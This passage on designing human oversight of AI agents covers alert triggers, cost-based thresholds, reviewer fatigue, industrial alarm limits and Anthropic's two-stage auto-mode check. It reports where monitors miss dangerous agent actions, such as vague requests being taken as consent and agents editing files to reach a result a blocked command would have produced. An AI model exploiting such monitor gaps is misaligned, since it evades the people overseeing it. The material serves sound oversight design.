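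The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. A detector that only flags events is safer in this respect because it only analyses information, but the agent it watches goes well beyond analysis. Onnasch and colleagues summarized the experiments by statistical significance, so their summary is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

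Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questions whether the laboratory pattern applies to complex industrial work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation was unsuitable for testing the idea, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that it may have included too few people to detect an effect. They also pointed out that some of the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack pattern.

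One difficult and expensive experiment that found no effect is weak evidence that none exists. The nuclear operators may have coped because they know their plant well and regularly rehearse its failures, which is the kind of investment Bainbridge thought highly automated systems would need. Most people supervising AI agents have never practised taking over from one, so in that respect they are more like the laboratory participants than the nuclear operators. Anyone setting up exception-first monitoring for them should expect recovery to suffer unless those people train for it.

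### How developers combine the three forms

Developers seldom supervise all their work in the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of software agents, 12 of whom worked for the same large company as the researchers. One interviewee read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, because colleagues would expect the interviewee to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. A third kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete.

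Some had also invented their own exception rules, looking more closely when a run took unusually long or a conversation had unusually many turns, since agents tended to lose track of the task in long sessions. These rules would miss an agent that went wrong quickly.

Several of the developers' complaints are about late handover. One wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, and spent quite a while working out how to do it in code they hadn't written. Others found that an agent that had gone off course rarely recovered when they corrected it partway through, so it was quicker to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. After each repair they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had altered something else. If a review takes ten minutes and the work needs three rounds, the intervention takes half an hour, and one person can supervise fewer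 agents.

Developers try to avoid these problems by doing more work at the start. Park and colleagues found that people put effort into a detailed plan so that they could watch less afterwards, and one Reddit user reported leaving agents to run for days after making a good plan. Some had a second agent criticize the plan until the two agents agreed. Planning is a good time to pay close attention, because the user still knows exactly what they want and the agent hasn't done anything yet. But several developers in the interview study then judged the finished work partly by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

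One developer quoted by Park and colleagues still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand, partly to understand what the agent was building. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest this is a sensible way to prepare for a handover. However, neither study measured whether any of these mixtures caught more faults, and both relied on experienced users who had chosen to work with agents.

### Choosing a form of supervision

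The choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action, how soon it could do harm, whether a detector can recognize trouble, and how many actions there are.

An agent that edits files in a project with good backups can work first and report later, because the worst result is some lost time. Approval suits actions that can't be undone, such as emailing customers, as long as they are rare and the request includes what the person needs to know, like the full text and the list of recipients. The person setting up the scheme should test whether an action is reversible, because restoring a deleted database from last night's backup, for example, still loses today's orders.

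An alert can prevent harm only if a person has time to notice it, understand the problem and intervene. In the earlier example, an agent waited five minutes for attention and the user then needed another five. If the agent can copy a customer list to a public website in two minutes, the user will respond too late to prevent the leak and can only clean up afterwards. Such an action has to require a person's approval or be blocked automatically. But a cloud-computing bill that rises gradually over a day leaves plenty of time to respond to an alert.

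Handover can be much easier if the detector pauses the agent when raising an alert. The pause delays the work, but unlike Dekker and Woods's controllers, the user can then step in early and study a situation that is no longer getting worse. However, each false alarm then wastes the agent's time as well as the user's, and a pause at the wrong moment could leave a database half converted.

Exception-first monitoring is a poor choice where no detector can catch the likely faults, such as a program that runs without errors but calculates the wrong thing. A person can instead review the finished result before it takes effect. Continuous watching makes sense for short periods of unusual risk, such as an agent's first run on a live system, when an expert might recognize trouble that no rule covers. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour for effective visual attention is a rough guide to how long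 those periods should be.

An automated system can take too many actions for people to approve each one. The invented firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day. At one minute each, approving them all would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days without a break. The firm's detector raises 109 alerts a day, which take a little over seven hours to review at four minutes each. One person could handle them, but would be busy for about 90 per cent of the day, well above the 70 per cent at which performance suffers. To stay within that limit, the firm would have to reduce the alerts to about 84 a day or find a second supervisor.

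Sometimes the criteria conflict, and no form of supervision is good enough. If an agent sends thousands of emails an hour, a person can't approve each one, no detector will reliably spot a false promise to a customer, and nobody can recall the messages afterwards. The firm would do better to change the task, for example by having the agent write drafts and releasing them in batches after someone has read a sample.

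## Deciding what counts as an exception

Exception-first monitoring works only if someone defines an exception precisely enough for a detector to recognize it. Most definitions use one or more of five triggers: a fixed limit, a rule about forbidden actions, a departure from normal patterns, a model's judgement, or the absence of an expected signal. Each trigger misses some kinds of problems even when it is carefully tuned.

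### What each trigger cannot see

A fixed limit flags any measurement that crosses a set value, such as an agent's daily spending when it exceeds $100. Limits are easy to explain and test, but ten agents that each waste $90 a day would not trigger this one. Limits also need adjusting as conditions change. People tend to adjust them until the alerts match their expectations, and *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) warns that the alerts then often catch only the kinds of anomaly reviewers already know about.

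A rule about forbidden actions flags any action on a list, such as deleting a database. Axelsson notes that rules of this kind catch known attacks quickly but are poor at catching unfamiliar ones, so somebody has to keep the list up to date. A rule that checks one action at a time also can't detect when permitted actions combine into something forbidden. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to publish web pages, but it shouldn't publish the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addresses this problem.

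Rules can also lose coverage as people maintain them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent concerned true attacks, or roughly two to 13 a day. In another 49 per cent, the rule correctly matched the activity it described, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Maintainers silence such alerts by adding exclusions to the rule, and these accumulate and persist. An exclusion for one department's nightly file transfer might also hide a thief who copies files in the same way.

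A detector that looks for departures from normal patterns can detect misuse that nobody foresaw. But it can't detect harm that was part of the pattern from the start, such as an agent that has copied passwords into its logs since its first day. Axelsson adds that an attacker may be able to train the detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The detector also treats legitimate new work as abnormal.

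A model can judge cases that no rule covers, but only from the information it receives, and its verdict may depend on irrelevant details of its instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small models records of agents' behaviour and a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. For one model, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Harmless rewording had no such effect on a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but two runs of an identical prompt still disagreed about 6 per cent of the time.

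The last trigger is a missing report. An agent might report every ten minutes that it is still working, and an alert goes out if a report doesn't arrive. Like the Reddit user's monitor for stalled agents, this catches an agent that has stopped but not one that is doing the wrong thing. It can also catch a detector that has stopped working. Reviewers in the public-health system couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or miscalibrated alerting. A regular signal would have shown them that the system was running, but not that its limits were right.

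A firm can combine triggers so that one catches problems that another misses. But if any one of them can raise an alert, their false alarms add up too.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose the detector estimates the probability, p, that an action is a real problem. Letting the action pass costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm, provided that a flag always leads to a catch and a catch costs nothing. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

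p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm takes three minutes to check and a miss takes 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, to repair, the threshold for an alert is a 3 ÷ 3,003, or about 0.1 per cent, chance of harm. The system should therefore alert the supervisor to an action even if it is 99.8 per cent likely to be harmless, because checking a thousand harmless actions takes 50 hours, the same as repairing one miss.

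*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of the rule that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In its example of a bank checking card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of its value. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent. A firm's agents likewise need different thresholds for different actions, with a lower one for deleting a live database than for deleting a draft.

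Using Elkan's threshold directly requires a calibrated model and representative data, according to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. If a model is calibrated, about one in a thousand of the actions given a 0.1 per cent probability of being a problem are problems. Checking this is laborious, because 10,000 such actions would contain only about ten problems. Many detectors give only a yes or no instead of a probability. A firm can still use the same costs to compare these detectors by adding up what each one's false alarms and misses would cost.

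The calculation also rests on an unstated assumption that the person responds equally well however many alerts arrive. If the person recognizes only a fraction q of the real problems they see, the threshold becomes C_false ÷ (C_false + q × C_miss). Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If a supervisor did no better with alerts, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, because the supervisor would miss most of the real problems flagged. But q may depend on the threshold, since a lower threshold produces more alerts and people may read each one less carefully.

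In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed the detector and the person as one system. In their mathematical model, the detector and the person each receive a noisy version of what is happening, and the two versions partly overlap. The detector alerts the person, who may look at the data and decide whether the alert is right. Designers usually set the alert threshold to give the detector alone the best balance of catches and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this doesn't give the best result for the pair, because overall performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring. Setting the threshold with the person's workload in mind could improve performance a great deal.

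In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the same problem for coding agents. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the detector sent the reviewer every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only 64 per cent of actions. Turan assumed the reviewer's decline rather than measuring it, so the results show only what would happen if people tired in that way.

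Reviewing more alerts can mean detecting fewer attacks, even if the reviewer never tires. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled a security analyst who correctly recognizes 90 per cent of real attacks. When the analyst reviewed every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate after review fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent, because the analyst dismissed some genuine alerts.

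### Precision and the two-stage check

The costs determine where to set the threshold, but the supervisor also needs to know how many of the resulting alerts will be real. Axelsson derives the formula for precision from Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of an alert given a problem to the probability of a problem given an alert:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

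The catch rate is the share of real problems that the detector flags. Anthropic has published some rates for its auto mode that can be used in the formula. It described the mode's two-stage check in March 2026. In the first stage, a model gives a one-word verdict on each action and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.

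Two-stage monitoring saves time and computing costs because the model reasons at length only about the few actions that the first stage flags as suspicious. It also greatly reduces false alarms. But the second stage can only clear flags, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage missed, and it sometimes clears an action that was rightly flagged.

Suppose the invented firm, with ten dangerous actions among 10,000 a day, used this check as its detector:

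| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms a day | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions caught a day | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Total alerts a day | 858 | 48 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes 809 false alarms a day and loses about one catch. Counting three minutes for each false alarm and 50 hours for each miss, the errors total about 75 hours a day with the first stage alone and about 87 with both stages. But this comparison assumes that people find every real problem among the 858 alerts. If they overlooked even 3 per cent of those problems, while still finding all the ones on the shorter list, the two-stage check would have the lower total.

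The published rates come from different sets of actions. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but the miss rates in the table come from only 52 dangerous ones. With so few, the true rate behind the 17 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include harm that nobody noticed. On a third set, 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the two stages missed 5.7 per cent. The firm's supervisor would see far fewer than 48 alerts if the check worked as it does in Claude Code, because most flags go back to the agent as refusals.

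The check did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, where the instructions deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. It missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous actions it judged and flagged 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Harmless actions were therefore slightly more likely to be flagged than dangerous ones, so a supervisor could learn almost nothing from a flag on these tasks. When actions that never reached the check are included, 81.0 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. When an agent couldn't use the expected command to clean something up, it often edited a file to the same effect.

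These tasks are much harder than ordinary work, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figures. Anthropic has also since changed the check, following tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In August, it reported that the changes had cut the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. It gave no new false-alarm rate, so nobody can recalculate the precision.

A test with too many dangerous actions can also make a poor detector look useful. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,215 access requests, of which 448 were forbidden. Adding a second reviewer to the best one prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. Using the time estimates above, checking the extra false alarms takes about nine hours and preventing the miss saves 50, so the second reviewer appears worthwhile. At the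 invented firm, the same rates would add about 2,200 false alarms a day, or 111 hours of checking, and prevent one miss every six or seven weeks.

### Danger and consent

Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent's claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion might lead the check to classify it as safe. The check also doesn't receive the files and web pages that the agent reads, since these may contain an attacker's instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, the check can still detect that the agent is trying to send them and that the user never asked for this.

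If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, a check without access to the agent's messages or the results of its commands can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Still, the check did worse on the dangerous actions when Anthropic gave it that access. It missed the fewest when Anthropic hid the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and results, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The August version gives the check more facts about the agent's environment, such as whether the destination for some code is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts help because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

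In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, which can destroy colleagues' work. The check detects the overwriting but treats the vague request as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

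The same command can be legitimate in one case and forbidden in another, so a list of dangerous commands can't determine what counts as an exception. To test how well automated reviewers handle this problem, Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation, such as a refund, and four versions of the evidence about who had authorized it. Two versions made the operation legitimate and two made it forbidden. Of the eight reviewers tested, two judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, which looked only for harmful content, approved every legitimate operation and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

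The study also found that a blocked action doesn't always mean the reviewer recognized a problem. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a detailed report on each of 160 cases, it failed to produce a usable decision for at least 117. The system blocked all of those operations, so counting blocks would have made the model look strict when it was just failing to complete the reports.

### Disagreement about what is risky

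All these calculations assume that every action is either a real problem or not. Turan tested this assumption with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Three reviewers labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The third reviewer, who was concerned with strict compliance, mostly agreed with the cautious one. Kappa was 0.71 for that pair, and 0.42 and 0.47 for the pairs that included the pragmatic reviewer.

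However, these reviewers were AI models playing people with different attitudes to risk. This built some disagreement into the experiment, so the figures can't show how much real reviewers would disagree.

Studies with human raters have mostly found higher agreement. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent had behaved safely over a whole task, and they agreed on 128 of 160 tasks. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged the safety of single actions and were unanimous on 70 of 84. *AURA-Eval* excluded scenarios without a clear user request, which a supervisor at work has to handle. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse requests that combined pictures and text, and they agreed on 85.5 per cent of 27,819 labels.

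The best evidence that people can agree on the risk of agents' actions comes from *AgentBoundary* (2026), where repeated ratings on a four-point scale were identical 91.5 per cent of the time. But agreement is easy if most of the actions are plainly harmless. When the ratings differed, they almost always differed by more than one point, so the disagreements weren't minor.

Even a little disagreement matters when real problems are rare. If two reviewers at the invented firm disagreed about only 1 per cent of its actions, they would label 100 actions a day differently, ten times the number assumed to be dangerous. The firm then couldn't be confident whether its detector's false-alarm rate was 0.4 per cent or 1 per cent, because the answer would depend on whose labels it used.

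People seem to agree more readily about what an action does than about whether to allow it. For the experiment with a simulated day of 18 actions, Yan had three people sort 120 software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale similar to kappa. But when 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action, 12 let the assistant read private messages and 22 refused. The numbers were the same for reading bank transactions and for deleting an old timesheet. The participants may have differed in their preferences rather than in how dangerous they thought the actions were, but a detector still has to either flag or ignore each action.

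One solution is to keep more than one set of labels. *AgentAuditor* (2025) provides strict and lenient labels for ambiguous cases. According to Weng and colleagues, about 10 per cent of its safety records are ambiguous. When they switched their AI judges from a strict policy to a lenient one, between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, nearly always from unsafe to safe. They had chosen a sample in which half the records were ambiguous, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use. Still, whoever writes the policy can greatly change the number of alerts without changing the detector.

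The firm therefore has to decide how strict to be and write that down in terms reviewers can apply. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied cared whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could find out afterwards what had happened. These questions are easier to answer consistently than "Is this risky?" When Jing and colleagues gave three security experts a written policy and evidence of who had authorized what, all three agreed on 186 of 200 cases. Before switching a detector on, a firm could ask two people to label a few hundred of its own agents' actions under a draft policy. If they disagree about an action, the policy probably needs to cover it more clearly.

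## Keeping the number of alerts within human capacity

A clear policy can still produce more alerts than anyone can read. At the invented firm, the first stage of Anthropic's check would raise 858 alerts a day if used alone. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 43 hours, a full day's work for more than five people. The two-stage check would raise 48, which one person could review in about 2.4 hours. Process plants have had written guidance on alert load since the 1990s.

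### Alarm limits in process plants

Plants mostly follow one of three publications. EEMUA 191, as engineers call it, is a guide from an association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard is ISA-18.2, for which the International Society of Automation (ISA) lists the 2016 edition. The international standard is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, now in its second edition (2022).

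According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three set the maximum manageable load for an operator at a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes. EEMUA's original 1999 guide set a stricter target of less than one alarm every ten minutes, but accepted two as manageable and warned that five would probably be too demanding, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

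An average can hide short bursts. An operator who gets 100 alarms in ten minutes and another 100 over the rest of the day averages only 1.4 every ten minutes. Plants therefore also watch for alarm floods, periods when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage. In an example from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Typical targets listed by Emerson, which makes control systems, are to keep floods to less than 1 per cent of the time, or about 14 minutes a day, and to take action above 5 per cent.

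These limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them. Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested them on a pipeline simulator with 39 student volunteers. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports that the students responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but significantly more slowly to 20. The 2015 journal version, which has the same title, recommends no more than one alarm a minute, five times the usual limit on the long-term average.

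Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators at higher alarm rates, for an hour at a time. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. When the operators repeated part of the student experiment, they responded about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes, but no faster at 10 alarms per ten minutes.

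Chemical Processing concludes that the published limits are conservative. That seems fair for alarms alone, but the participants had no other work, whereas real operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues and keep records. An hour in a simulator can't show how someone responds at the end of a long shift.

Real plants don't always stay within the limits. One survey of 37 operator consoles found a monthly average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. Another survey, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, found an average of five, and monthly peaks of 31 to 50 at nearly all the consoles. These peaks exceed the highest rate in the simulator tests.

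A firm supervising AI agents should limit the time its reviewers spend on alerts, rather than copy the figure of 12 alerts an hour. The professionals in the simulator spent between 19 and 26 seconds on each alarm, so 12 would take them four to five minutes. If each alert about an agent took three minutes, 12 would take 36 minutes of every hour. To set the limit, the firm needs to measure how long a typical alert takes.

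A low alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that people respond. HPOG, a human-factors group in the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. The operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, or only two or three every ten minutes even if a single operator received them all. During one incident, the plant produced 8,500 alarms, at 12 a minute. Operators who had learned to ignore the everyday alarms were poorly prepared to pick out the important ones among so many.

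### The Milford Haven explosion

The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows how a flood of alarms can hide the cause of an accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces the explosion to a severe electrical storm on the morning of 24 July. The storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire. The fire forced operators to shut down the unit that fed the rest of the cracking plant, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. By the end of the morning, only one of the cracking plant's units was still running.

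A faulty valve had closed the outlet of a vessel, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which leads to a flame that burns off waste gas. The flare system couldn't handle so much liquid, and a pipe failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. They exploded about five hours after the first disturbance, and the fires burned until Tuesday evening.

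During those five hours, the operators had time to work out that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. However, Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how alarms arrived faster than the operators could respond. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had high priority, although many were only informational, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones. The operators missed key information that could have prevented the explosion.

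Fewer alarms might not have been enough. The control panel had no overview of the process that would have made the imbalance obvious, and the display showed the wrong valve position. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification made without assessing its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Its investigators recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, but said that the plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. A 1998 research report for HSE found that similar alarm problems were widespread in industry.

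### Reducing the number of alarms

A few alarms often cause much of the load. In Emerson's table, the target is for the ten most frequent alarms to make up about 5 per cent or less of all alarms, and action is needed above 20 per cent. In a plant above that limit, fixing those ten could reduce the total by a fifth.

The simplest fix is to remove alarms that don't require the operator to do anything. Plants do this in a review called rationalization, in which engineers must justify, document and prioritize each alarm. Information for maintenance staff or managers can go to them separately. Removing an alarm is risky, though, because one that the operator can't act on may still matter to someone else. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a display that shows submarine crews the security of their own computer network.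 Some of its alerts concern faults that only a depot can repair, and others have been present since installation and never clear. Hiding these alerts would make the display easier to use, but an attacker could still exploit a weakness that the crew can't fix at sea, so staff ashore should have a list of them.

Removing alerts about legitimate activity may also leave far too many for people to handle. In the security centre where legitimate business activity set off about half the alerts, silencing that half would still leave about 12,000 on the quietest day.

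Setting priorities determines which alarms wait, though it doesn't reduce their number. The usual advice is to make about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. When alarms arrived at high rates in the simulator, both students and professionals kept dealing with the more important ones by spending less time on the others. The students responded significantly faster when the list was grouped by priority than when it was ordered by time. Most of the professionals preferred the grouped list, but the improvement in their response times was not statistically significant.

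Prioritising alarms means that low-priority ones get less attention, and a serious fault may first appear as one of them. If the firm gave high priority to 5 per cent of its 48 daily alerts, that would be two or three a day, but about eight concern real problems. Most of the real problems would therefore have medium or low priority, so the firm can't treat those alerts as optional.

A measurement that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. A dead band prevents this by using different values to start and clear the alarm. For example, an alarm that starts when spending reaches $100 an hour might clear only when spending falls below $90. IChemE's definition of a flood also has a dead band, because a flood starts above ten alarms and ends below five. A delay filters out brief disturbances by raising the alarm only if the condition lasts for, say, 30 seconds.

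The dead band and the delay both reduce the number of alerts, but they withhold some information. With the dead band, spending that falls to $95 and then climbs to $300 doesn't raise a second alert, so a user who has dismissed the first may miss the increase. The delay takes up time the operator might need, and it can hide a short event completely. It suits monitoring a cloud-computing bill but not an agent that could delete a database, because the deletion may finish before the alert appears.

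Some alarms make sense only in certain operating states. A low-flow alarm, for example, is useful only when the pump is running. Engineers can have such alarms suppressed automatically in other states, along with alarms from equipment that is out of service. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post for engineers, also mentions suppressing a high-level alarm once the more urgent "high-high" alarm has gone off. But suppression by state works only if the system registers the state correctly. At Milford Haven, a rule that silenced an alarm whenever the outlet valve was open would have silenced it while the valve was shut, because the system showed the valve as open. A firm that mutes alerts during maintenance faces a similar risk if nobody records that the maintenance has finished.

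Grouping helps when one fault causes many alerts. If a database stops working and 40 agents fail as a result, the supervisor needs one alert with a count, not 40 alerts. Some plants also mark the first alarm in a group, because it may be closest to the cause. But a group can hide a second problem. If the alarm system at Milford Haven had grouped that Sunday's alarms under "electrical storm", the operators would have had a much shorter list, but they could have missed the overfilled vessel. A grouped alert should therefore be easy to open and should change visibly when a new type of alert joins it.

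### Why queues grow before anyone is fully occupied

A reviewer with 2.4 hours of work in an eight-hour day is busy for 30 per cent of the time. Tripling the number of alerts would still leave less than eight hours of work, but it would cause longer delays because alerts arrive at irregular intervals. A reviewer can't use a quiet 20 minutes to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet, and when several arrive together, all but one must wait.

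A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait when alerts arrive at random, most take little time and a few take much longer:

average wait = average handling time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

For one reviewer who takes three minutes on average, this gives:

| Alerts in eight hours | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 80 | 50% | 3 minutes |
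| 112 | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 144 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 152 | 95% | 57 minutes |

Adding the last eight alerts a day more than doubles the wait. These are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter waits than those in the bottom rows. If every alert took exactly three minutes, the waits would halve, but they would still rise steeply as the number of alerts grows.

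At this pace, the guideline of keeping people busy no more than 70 per cent of the time would allow 112 alerts a day. Alerts would then wait an average of seven minutes, which is fine for a paused agent but not for one that may be copying customer records. If two reviewers instead of one shared a single queue of 144 alerts a day, the average wait would fall from 27 minutes to less than one.

In the simulator experiments, low-priority alarms began to back up at 30 alarms per ten minutes, when the professionals took almost 26 seconds over each. If each alarm occupied them for all of that time, they were receiving 13 minutes of work every ten minutes. At 15 alarms per ten minutes and 19 seconds each, they were receiving less than five minutes of work.

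The formula assumes that alerts are independent, which they often aren't. If a shared service fails and 40 agents each raise an alert, a lone reviewer has two hours of work, and an alert about an unrelated break-in may wait until all of it is done if it arrives last. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the things that can go wrong when agents interact. The firm should therefore check how many alerts arrive in its busiest ten minutes as well as over the whole day.

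### When sending more to the reviewer reduces safety

Long queues delay good decisions, but overload may also make the decisions worse. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer represents this with a formula for reliability, the probability that the reviewer recognizes a dangerous action:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is their capacity, the number they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, reliability drops to 50 per cent by the 50th request and reaches its minimum at the 65th.

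Turan ran 125 actions through this model at different detector thresholds. A dangerous action could get through either because the detector let it pass or because the tired reviewer approved it. The lowest total always came when the reviewer saw only part of the list:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share sent to reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when reviewer sees everything |
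|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer requests helps because harmless ones use up the reviewer's best attention. If 30 routine requests come before a dangerous one, the reviewer may already be tiring when it arrives. Before Turan accounted for reviewer fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send the reviewer almost everything, because the penalty for letting a forbidden action through was 50 times the penalty for a needless request.

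This peak in safety comes from the assumed decline in the reviewer's reliability, which nobody measured. If the reviewer were equally reliable throughout, even at 20 per cent, sending more actions would always catch more dangerous ones. The formula also leaves out breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, although Anthropic's testers did make errors. The percentages would also differ in ordinary use, because two-thirds of Turan's actions counted as dangerous.

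Experiments with people give mixed support for limiting the number of alerts. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but a shorter list didn't make Yan's participants any stricter. Even Yan's full list of 18 requests may have been too short to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue.

The order of the requests matters as much as their number. If the reviewer in Turan's model handled the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones to the end of the list could only increase the number of dangerous actions caught, so the peak would disappear. A reviewer can sort a batch of finished work this way, but not when agents are waiting for answers and the next request could be more dangerous than any so far. In that case, limiting the number of routine requests is more useful, and it also offers some protection against attackers who try to exhaust reviewers by flooding them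 with requests.

### AI triage in security operations centres

Security operations centres, where analysts look for break-ins on an organization's computers, have the same problem on a larger scale. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat-detection software, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams couldn't deal with 67 per cent of them and said that 83 per cent were false alarms. Even at only three minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 28 analysts working eight hours a day without a break. Vectra AI benefits from making the problem look serious, but a small team could keep up only if the survey greatly exaggerated the number of alerts.

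Many security operations centres now use AI agents to investigate alerts before an analyst sees them. This triage can greatly reduce the number of alerts that reach people, as OpenAI's automated reviewer does for coding agents. However, a security agent may also give the analyst a written account of its reasoning to check, and Conklin and colleagues warn that these accounts arrive faster than anyone can read them.

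Triage can therefore reduce the number of alerts without reducing the work. Suppose the invented firm's reviewer gets 109 alerts a day and spends three minutes on each, about five and a half hours in total. If AI triage cuts the alerts to 48 but reading the explanations raises the time per alert to seven minutes, the total is still about five and a half hours. A team should record the total review time before and after introducing triage, and which alerts the AI dismissed.

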